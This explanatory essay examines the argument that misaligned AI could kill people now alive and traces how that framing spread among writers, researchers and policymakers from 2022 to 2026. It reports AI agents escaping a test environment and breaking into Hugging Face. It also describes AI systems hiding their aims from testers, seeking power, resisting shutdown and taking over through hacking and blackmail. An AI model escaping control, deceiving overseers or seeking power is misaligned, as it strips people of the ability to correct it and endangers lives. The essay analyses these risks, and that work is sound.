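# The argument that misaligned AI could kill people alive today, and its use to motivate concern now

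## What the argument says, and the terms it depends on

People who worried about catastrophic artificial intelligence (AI) long argued mainly from the value of humanity's distant future. A different argument, which spread from 2022, is that AI systems with the wrong aims could kill people who are alive now, and that this is reason enough to act. The essayist Scott Alexander put it briefly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), written for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He wrote that if you are under about fifty, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know".

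### Misaligned AI, superintelligence and takeover

Misaligned AI, which Alexander calls unaligned, is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary system whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, though nobody wanted a world full of paperclips. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such a system need not hate anyone or be conscious. The definition excludes a system that does exactly what a terrorist or a dictator asks of it. People could die in large numbers that way too, but the danger then comes from whoever gives the orders, and the remedies are different.

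Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means systems that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*). Neither term is precise. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to define either one precisely because, he says, his reasoning does not depend on the exact definitions. Forecasts do depend on the definitions, since two people who give different dates for AGI may have different systems in mind.

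AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In the scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, a human-level system redesigns itself repeatedly, becomes superintelligent, and then has an incentive to "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings", because resources and its own survival help it achieve its aims. The "or" matters for Alexander's sentence because people could be suppressed without being killed. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines takeover more strictly. The systems must seize effectively all power, and power they gain through bargains with people that they then largely honour does not count.

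Official documents tend to use a wider term, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, applies it to cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a loss could be survivable, or even mild. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), draws an analogy to computer viruses, which have long spread in ways that are nearly impossible to reverse, yet the internet has not collapsed. An incident in which an AI system evades its supervisors is therefore some evidence about loss of control, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will die.

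### Death, extinction and existential catastrophe

Suppose misaligned AI systems try to seize power and kill half the people on Earth before the survivors regain control and rebuild. About four billion people would be dead, and Alexander's warning would have come true for many of his readers. But humanity would have survived and might still have a long and good future.

Human extinction is the death of every human being, and it can happen without mass killing. If some technology left everyone sterile, the species would die out while most people now alive lived out their natural lives. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this by distinguishing the loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction. Redwood Research counts a takeover as causing extinction if the last human dies because of it within 300 years, a period much longer than anyone now alive would ordinarily live.

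An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form. People survive in the last two. One example in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery.

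An AI takeover could go the same way. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a slight motive to spare people might therefore be enough, though the survivors might live in a shelter on a ruined planet. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gentler version, in which people live in material comfort but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Alexander's sentence would be false in that world, because nobody need have died, but most writers on existential risk would still count the outcome among the gravest catastrophes.

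Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill are guesswork. In notes that the author describes as low-effort and very speculative, Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would kill around 50 per cent of living people in expectation, with around a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction. Deaths in these figures include cases where an AI system alters someone's mind without informed consent, if the change makes them an extremely different person or is one they would consider as bad as dying.

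If Greaves is right, an AI takeover could also kill every person alive without being an existential catastrophe. She argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are also intelligent and sentient. She extends the point to AI that is not itself sentient, if it goes on to create large numbers of beings who live well. The term therefore differs greatly from the fear Alexander was appealing to, which is about people being killed.

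### Whose lives count

Alexander offered his sentence as a substitute for a pitch that began with longtermism. In a comment under Alexander's post, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished longtermism, the view that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations, from strong longtermism, the view that protecting them is the key moral priority of our time. Someone can accept longtermism and still give poverty or disease equal priority.

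Greaves and MacAskill state the strong view more exactly. They take the far future to start surprisingly late, say a hundred years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after that date than before it.

The main support for the thesis is the astronomical-value argument, which multiplies the number of future lives by a small reduction in the chance of extinction. A deliberately modest future, with ten billion lives per century for ten thousand centuries and nobody living beyond Earth, contains 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Lowering the chance of imminent extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill prefer an estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lives, which gives some weight to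 space settlement and conscious digital minds, and on that figure the same reduction is worth ten quadrillion lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and they suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. On the modest estimate, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives. Almost all of that value belongs to people who do not yet exist. Greaves and MacAskill concede that one controversial assumption, about how to treat very small probabilities, may be essential to their case.

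Many people reject the first step and do not think that a life which never begins is a loss to anyone. Person-affecting views express this idea by holding that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. Bostrom uses a simple version that counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he contrasts it with an impersonal perspective that includes all possible future generations. Greaves notes that it is less settled than one might expect what person-affecting views imply about extinction. The deaths are plainly bad for those who die, but philosophers dispute whether the absence of people afterwards makes extinction worse.

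One practical difference, raised in the discussion under Alexander's post, is how much worse it is for a disaster to kill everyone than almost everyone. If only people alive today count, raising the death toll from 99 to 100 per cent of the population is as bad as raising it from 80 to 81 per cent, because each adds about 80 million deaths. For a longtermist, the increase from 99 to 100 per cent is worse by many orders of magnitude, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. The two camps might therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about bunkers, food reserves and other measures meant mainly to keep a small number of people alive.

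### When the danger strikes, and when the value would be realised

Discussions of "near-term" and "long-term" risk often confuse when a catastrophe would happen with when the value it destroys would have been realised. An AI takeover in 2040 would happen within the expected lifetime of most people now alive. By a longtermist's count, however, the value it destroyed would lie mostly in the thousands or millions of years that follow, including the year 30,000, Alexander's example of a remote concern. On the modest estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, today's eight billion people make up less than one ten-thousandth of what is at stake. Greaves treats this as typical of existential catastrophes, with most of the loss spread across the whole of the future and comparatively little in the event itself.

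So a longtermist can be as alarmed about the next decade as someone who cares only about people alive today. The two differ over the second question. This is also a problem for "existential risk", the label Alexander preferred for general audiences. An existential risk is a risk to humanity's long-term potential, so the phrase refers to distant generations just as "longtermism" does, whenever the catastrophe happens. This is easy to miss because "existential" sounds like "extinction". A speaker who wants to appeal to listeners' own survival would do better to talk about extinction, or death, in the next few decades.

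Unlike the older, longtermist argument, the argument from living people also relies on a premise about timelines, the field's term for forecasts of when AGI or a similar level of AI will arrive. Suppose the best forecasts for dangerous AI moved from 2040 to 2140. For a longtermist, nearly all the future lives would still be at stake, though there would be more time to prepare. Someone who counts only people already born would have almost nothing left to worry about, because nearly all of them would have died of something else by then, barring a great extension of human lifespans.

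### Risk, priority and persuasion

People who repeat Alexander's sentence usually mean more than that something might happen. They may be making any of three claims:

- **The risk claim:** misaligned AI has a substantial chance of killing people now alive.
- **The priority claim:** this risk deserves high priority even if future people count for nothing.
- **The persuasion claim:** stressing the danger to living people wins more concern than stressing future generations.

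A reader can accept the risk claim and still reject much of what people conclude from it. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. In that model, launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. A reader who accepts the model could believe the danger is enormous and still think it wrong to give up the technology. The result shows that a high risk to the living is not, by itself, an argument for stopping. It does not show that safety research is a waste, and Bostrom's later models often favour some delay.

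The priority claim also depends on what it costs to reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe from AI, which they chose as a highly conservative figure, and assume that a billion dollars would reduce that risk by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. If only the eight billion people alive today count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety costs about three times as much per life as malaria prevention, though on the same assumptions it was far more cost-effective when future people counted. If the risk were 1 per cent, or if the money reduced the 0.1 per cent risk by a tenth instead of a hundredth, AI safety would cost $1,250 per life, less than bednets. So the priority claim could be true even of a risk that few people would call substantial,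 if reducing it were cheap enough.

Whether the message persuades people is a separate question, since they can be frightened into action by a false alarm or find a true one absurd. MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, warned that untested guesses about which messages will work can easily be wrong, and reported that many people "just hate the idea of AI risk". Another commenter, who often talked with newcomers to effective altruism, found it easier to interest them in future generations than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. These are anecdotes from an unusual group, but they are enough to show that the persuasion claim could be false even if the other two were true.

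Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence on the risk claim comes from arguments about how AI systems acquire aims and power, experiments on current models, incidents with deployed systems, and forecasts. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step of a causal pathway does not automatically support the rest. If a model deceives its testers, we learn something about control but very little about whether such a system could kill billions. The risk claim does not require literal extinction, so its burden of proof is lighter than the one Sienicki and Sienicki set for extinction, but heavier than the burden of showing that AI could cause serious disruption.

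Assessing the priority claim requires evidence on how much risk a given sum removes, what else the money could do, and what people now alive would lose if AI came later. The claim also contains a moral premise about whose lives count, which no measurement can settle. The persuasion claim is the easiest to test directly, because researchers can show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses. However, people who report more worry on a questionnaire won't necessarily donate, vote or change careers because of it.

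## The written record: how the framing was introduced and taken up

The persuasion claim began as advice from recruiters to other recruiters. In early 2022 two writers urged people in effective altruism to open with the danger to the listener and everyone the listener knows, instead of with future generations. This way of presenting AI risk ("the framing" below) reached magazine readers within about a year, and by 2026 researchers who had left AI companies were using it in posts that millions of people saw.

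Such texts are good evidence of who adopted the framing and, where the writers explained it, what they hoped to achieve, but poor evidence of how readers responded, because the writers mostly had only their impressions of that.

### Nanda's minimum case

In February 2022, Neel Nanda published *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* for people who ran introductory courses and gave careers advice in effective altruism. He worked full time on AI safety and had just joined the AI company Anthropic, but he did not think of himself as a longtermist. He had some sympathy with person-affecting views and gave people now alive significantly more weight than people in the distant future. Still, he thought these disagreements with longtermism had "basically no important implications" for what he should do.

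Nanda bases his case on at least a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance that a pandemic, probably an engineered one, does so. He thought that either would justify most of the movement's practical conclusions, including asking someone to consider a career in the field. The argument does not require a view about people who do not yet exist, since extinction within his lifetime would kill people whom almost every moral theory counts.

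He wanted introductory material to leave out strong longtermism, the equal value of future people, and Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, which rests on the vast number of lives the future could hold. By introductory material he meant a first conversation of ten minutes or more, or a beginners' discussion course. His main reason was to keep the argument short. He thought newcomers already find the two probabilities very strange, and that they might stop listening at any further premise.

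Nanda only sketched an argument for the 1 per cent figure. Evolution produced general intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers may well manage it too, and human ability need not be the ceiling. A system that is more capable than people, makes plans and understands how power works might have reasons to take power. People might then survive only if the system allowed it, as gorillas now survive only if humans allow it. Nanda's own estimate was 10 to 20 per cent, with high uncertainty. He used 1 per cent as a threshold for action, low enough that a reader could think him far too pessimistic and still accept the conclusion.

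His caveats limit the case more than the title suggests. He thought newcomers were right to be sceptical, but that the arguments deserved a few hours' reading before anyone dismissed them. He conceded that the moral philosophy may matter a great deal more for readers who reject both probabilities. He called literal extinction a very high bar, because it would have to include Australian farmers, submarine crews and people in bunkers. The collapse of civilisation would be bad enough for him, whereas a longtermist would care much more about the difference between collapse and extinction. He also accepted that people can reasonably object to spending heavily on a danger that may never arrive, but replied that everyone wants the chance of disaster with bridges and planes to be far below 0.1 per cent.

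Nanda also cautioned that people drawn in by two frightening numbers might accept the conclusion without learning to compare causes, which is how effective altruists had arrived at AI. He noted that if the movement had made a similar pitch for global poverty in its early years, it might never have moved on to other causes. He accepted that risk, but wanted newcomers to learn to compare causes later.

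He also granted that someone could accept both numbers and still think climate change, poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. Commenters on the post thought this was more than a caveat. If a reader can believe in the 1 per cent and still reasonably work for farm animals, the number shows that AI risk is very important but not that it is the *most* important problem, and longtermism may be needed to show that. Nanda replied to one critic that a 1 per cent chance of extinction in his lifetime, with fewer than 500 people in the world working on it, seemed to him entirely sufficient. The response was that people also need to be persuaded that there is a good plan for reducing the risk. Nanda thought most disagreements were about facts, and that the moral ones could wait until later in the conversation. That is a good reason to discuss the facts first, but it does less to support the claim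 that AI risk should take priority, because that claim may still depend on a moral premise.

### Alexander's complaint about the brand

Two months later Scott Alexander complained, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, that longtermism was becoming effective altruism's brand. His examples were the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book *What We Owe the Future*. He thought the word rarely helped in practice and might do harm.

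AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, was Alexander's central example of a cause that people wrongly treated as a matter for the distant future. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. A fifty-year-old in 2022 would be eighty in 2052, which presumably explains the age limit in his warning. He admitted that the warning was "deliberately inflammatory". Cotra forecast only when powerful AI would arrive, so the word "might" in Alexander's warning has to cover the uncertainty about whether it would kill anyone.

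He then argued that people who care about the long run and thoughtful people who care about the short run rarely disagree in practice. The pandemic and nuclear projects that longtermist funds supported were mostly meant to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. Longtermists might in principle spend more on raising annual economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point, which compounds over centuries, or on gradually improving humanity's values. But the ones he knew seldom worked on either except for the nearer-term benefits. They expected AI to end or transform civilisation within about a hundred years, so they too planned for the coming century.

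Alexander had to invent a choice on which longtermists and people who count only the living would clearly disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war, because of all the people who would otherwise never be born. Alexander conceded that he had made the poverty option certain only to make the two options equal, and a rough cost comparison convinced him that real donors would seldom face such a choice. His conclusion depends on what donors could fund in 2022, and MacAskill warned in his reply that any such agreement between the two views was fragile.

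Alexander therefore preferred to talk about existential risk with people who were not philosophers. Listeners could see at once why the problem mattered without first accepting disputed philosophy, and nobody could accuse the speaker of coldness towards people who are suffering now. Listeners would also direct their objections at whether we are likely to die soon, which he thought was the important question, rather than at whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions in the year 30,000. This last advantage holds even if listeners remain unconvinced. But he thought philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

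Dozens of later posts and comments link to this post, some as late as 2025. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, from July 2022, borrowed the idea to calculate the risk to a single person. But *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, from August 2022, also links to it, so the links are evidence that people noticed the argument, not that they agreed with it.

### Survival as a motive, and Zabel's doubt

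In August 2022, a co-founder of the effective altruism group at Microsoft argued that telling people AI may kill them and their families appeals to something other than altruism. The co-founder proposed a separate movement to prevent extinction, which could attract people by offering money, status and the chance to do something heroic, without requiring them to rethink their morals.

A commenter replied by supposing that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of ending the world this century, that the whole AI safety field can remove a tenth of that risk, and that one person does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. An altruist would value that chance at about 7,000 lives, while someone who cares only about staying alive would value it at less than 20 minutes of moderate exercise. So fear for oneself is a reason to want *somebody*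 to reduce the risk, but hardly a reason to spend one's own career on it. The co-founder answered that most people do not need to change careers, and that frightened citizens can support government programmes, such as testing wastewater for new pathogens, with almost no personal sacrifice.

In July 2022 Claire Zabel wrote a retreat memo that she published in June 2023. At Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, she had led the team that worked on expanding the longtermist part of the movement. With careers in mind, she wanted recruiters to say more about existential risk and about powerful technology arriving soon, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. Her version of the message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology, and that it is noble to try to stop this.

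She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how their movement had grown, and then learning that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would choose to introduce people to the problem through moral philosophy. She thought they did so because they had come in that way themselves and because the risks had once seemed more remote. She was also uneasy about the honesty of introducing people to something broader first if recruiters expect them to end up working on existential risk.

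The strongest objection Zabel could think of came from her own experience. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the existential-risk message alone, while a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. In 2023 she added that this had been more true the year before. Her observation is among the closest things to evidence about the framing's effect in these early texts, and it counts against the framing. But it is weak evidence, because recruiters had led with effective altruism for most of a decade, so most recruits would have come that way even if the existential-risk message was better. Zabel asked for a moderate shift of effort over a few years and a good deal of experimentation, which was sensible given the uncertainty.

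### The move to the public

The framing reached a much wider audience on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI since the early 2000s. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. When Business Insider reported on the letter, it had 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk. Yudkowsky had not signed it because he thought it understated the danger. If anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

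Nanda had asked readers to accept a 1 per cent chance and Alexander had written "might", but Yudkowsky treated death as the expected outcome. He gave no year. He predicted that if somebody built the system, everyone would die "shortly thereafter".

He also wrote about a particular child. His partner had emailed him that a girl called Nina had lost a tooth on the same day that GPT-4's exam results impressed people, and he described the grief of thinking that a daughter will not get the chance to grow up. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, a falling limit on the computing power anyone may use, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He said the framing was necessary because governments would agree to so much only if policymakers realised that otherwise "their own kids are going to die too".

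Yudkowsky's only evidence of the effect on listeners was anecdotal. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the extinction risk, tended to answer that maybe nobody should build AGI. Within two days of the article's publication, he had added two postscripts, one to reject the charge that he was calling for violence and one to deny that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He had written that countries should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. Alexander had hoped that talk of imminent death would keep the argument on whether the danger was real, but much of the argument over this article shifted to the airstrikes.

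Two months later, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk drew far more prominent support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

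The sentence mentions extinction, but it does not address the reader, give a date or a probability, or specify misaligned AI. People could sign it out of concern either for the far future, as a longtermist might, or only for those alive today. Its brevity made it easier for many people to agree to, but also means we can infer little from a signature about what the signatory expected to happen to living people. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does suggest a danger within policymakers' lifetimes. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, reinforced this when he told reporters that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

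In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this obstacle. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. The organisers wanted to change what respectable people felt able to say, which is a different aim from Yudkowsky's. A long list of famous names suits that aim better than a frightening story does.

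In September 2025 Yudkowsky returned to the stronger version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and say they do not mean this as hyperbole. Penguin, the book's British publisher, describes such a system as a "global suicide bomb" and says Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate halt to its development.

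As in the article, the prediction is conditional and has no date. It covers deaths as well as loss of control, which makes it stronger than many warnings about AI takeover and much bleaker than Redwood Research's estimate. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) treats the account of how people would lose control as central to the book. A reader might accept that account and still doubt that everyone would die.

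Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and found it odd that both camps in the argument over tone thought the message they sincerely believed was also the better publicity. One camp of worried people thought that moderate, careful language would keep universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thought that the public was tired of cautious messages and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly. This coincidence is a reason to distrust both camps' claims about publicity. For example, people who think extinction is nearly certain would want to say so whether or not it persuaded anyone, so their confidence that it persuades is weak evidence that it does.

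### Warnings from insiders in 2026

By September 2026, people who had recently worked on AI systems were using the framing. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Unlike most earlier writers, he both counted the reader among those who could die and gave a date. He was reporting his colleagues' beliefs, so checking the claim requires hearing from them.

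One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His response strongly supports Coxon's point that such fears are sincere, but it is weaker support for Coxon's date, since Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and Coxon's ends around 2030. Someone could hold Hubinger's view and think that most of the danger lies in the 2030s.

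Both men also said that current models pose no risk of extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst the models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. In other interviews he spoke of things being "out of control" by the end of 2027, and of colleagues who called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Those remarks concern when people might lose the ability to steer AI, or when companies make the decisive choices. Deaths could come years later or not at all, but the dates are easy to confuse in a news story.

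Coxon addressed some of his requests to his former colleagues. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that he asked them whether they wanted to begin training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also wanted companies to coordinate, and suggested that a temporary pause on making models more capable might be necessary. He had left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The timing makes it harder to accuse him of promoting the company's stock and is evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

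Mint reports that Coxon's resignation post received more than 125 million views, though that figure doesn't show how many people it persuaded. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reprinted one reply that accused Coxon of seeking attention while offering no solutions.

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, briefed members of the US Congress a week later, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* (2026). When asked how long lawmakers had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He told reporters afterwards that AI was going to get out of control unless people did something, and that "we need to slow down".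 The year is a deadline for safeguards, not a forecast that people will die in 2027.

Hinton came closer to the framing in remarks reported ten days after the briefing in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said that even without a malicious user, AI systems may derive subgoals that cause them "to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with the task it was given. The remark describes people as the victims but includes no date or probability, and "get rid of" could mean killing them or only removing them from power.

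The politicians around Hinton mostly talked about control. A few weeks earlier, the public had learned that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton called this a "little Chernobyl". Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* (2026) describes two responses in Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down dangerous systems. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and halt advanced development until safety rules were in place. A legislator can support either measure because of the break-in alone, without believing that AI will kill anyone's children. Yudkowsky had thought that only the fear of such deaths could win support for drastic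 measures. Sanders's bill is drastic, but the record doesn't show whether he proposed it because of that fear, the break-in or something else.

Hinton also briefed the European Union's leaders at their first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, together with Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. The framing was absent from the public remarks afterwards. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke about how many businesses use AI and about the €500 billion or more that Europe needs to invest in its own technology. António Costa, who presides over the leaders' meetings, said that Europe must make the most of AI's opportunities and control its risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026),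 but did not specify which risks. The leaders may have heard a warning about extinction in private and found it unconvincing, or taken it seriously but judged that it would sound wrong in a press statement. They agreed to discuss AI again in February 2027.

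## The theoretical case that misaligned AI could kill people

Yudkowsky, Coxon and Hinton were warning about systems that nobody has built yet, so they had no record of deaths to point to. Warnings like theirs depend on an argument about what such systems would do. Training may give an AI system aims that nobody intended. Whatever its aims, the system can usually achieve them better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A capable enough system, or many copies of one, could win a conflict with humanity over resources and whether it can be switched off, and people would die as a result.

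People who accept every earlier step of the argument still disagree about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone, about half of humanity, or fewer. The step from takeover to death is easy to overlook because losing to a stronger opponent sounds much the same as dying.

### How training could produce unintended aims

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report Carlsmith wrote while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes current machine learning as a search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour. Developers do not write the resulting system's objectives into it line by line, and they neither directly control nor understand them.

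The measure used to train a system may be faulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded according to how few dry tomato plants were visible and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good measure. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue keys as a goal in itself, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system making this sort of mistake. It is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person several tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

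Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, points out that the real examples show much less than it requires. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. The argument depends on a system that cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to achieve its aims. The known cases are far less extreme, and many involve very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, have learned a great deal about human morality. When Thorstad put the cancer example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, it refused to give anyone tumours and explained why.

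The refusal to spread tumours is a good answer to the fear that a powerful machine would take its instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to the fear that a system will understand what people want and pursue something else. Thorstad grants that a system which hoped to disempower humanity would gain nothing by telling us so, and such a system would presumably have refused too.

Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to avoid dangerous aims. He thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that active deception requires a fairly specific set of incentives, since the system has to care about being deployed and expect to gain by it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is far more pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that developers would need a mastery of a system's inner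 workings that nobody is close to having in order to make it thoroughly defer to people. Both men also discussed evolution, which selected people for reproductive success yet produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith did not think this was strong evidence about AI, because developers would be trying to prevent such a mismatch and evolution was not. Experiments on AI models provide more direct evidence on the question than either man's intuitions.

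### Why many aims would make power useful

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. His hypothetical paperclip-making AI, for example, needs metal and energy, and it cannot make paperclips if someone switches it off.

Thorstad thinks this conflates claims of very different strength. Power would help with many aims, but it does not follow that many agents would seek it at the expense of everything else they value, let alone seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

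Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claims mathematically. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

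Here V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Roughly, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve many different aims.

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several places to go, or shut itself down for good. If it values being shut down at 3 and everything in the rooms at 2 or less, it will shut itself down. But if we swap the 3 with the value of a place in one of the rooms, the agent will usually go there instead. The rooms contain more places than there are ways of being shut down, so most ways of shuffling the values favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents around them.

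Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He also shows how much the result depends on the counting. His example replaces the single shut-down state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents with shuffled values will prefer it to both rooms. By this reasoning, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Anyone who finds that absurd because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being shut down must also reject the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Moreover, an agent that avoids being switched off does not necessarily try to take over the world.

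These are serious objections to the theorem, which is about aims drawn more or less at random, since developers partly choose an AI system's aims. But people who worry about AI don't need the theorem. The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples, and whether an AI system would have them depends on how well its training went. Carlsmith's argument also requires only *some* deployed systems to seek power, whereas the claim that Thorstad attacks is about a wide range of agents. How much this reply helps depends on whether a few such systems could defeat everyone else, including any well-behaved AI systems on humanity's side.

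### Whether AI systems could win

Carlsmith stresses that a misaligned system that seeks power won't necessarily get it. It might break into computers, steal or earn money, run many copies of itself, hire or blackmail people, and take control of automated factories and weapons. Its copies might coordinate better than human groups. But defenders will have improved computer security by then, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and laboratory work takes time and attracts attention. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to the best human organisations, which will have their own AI systems.

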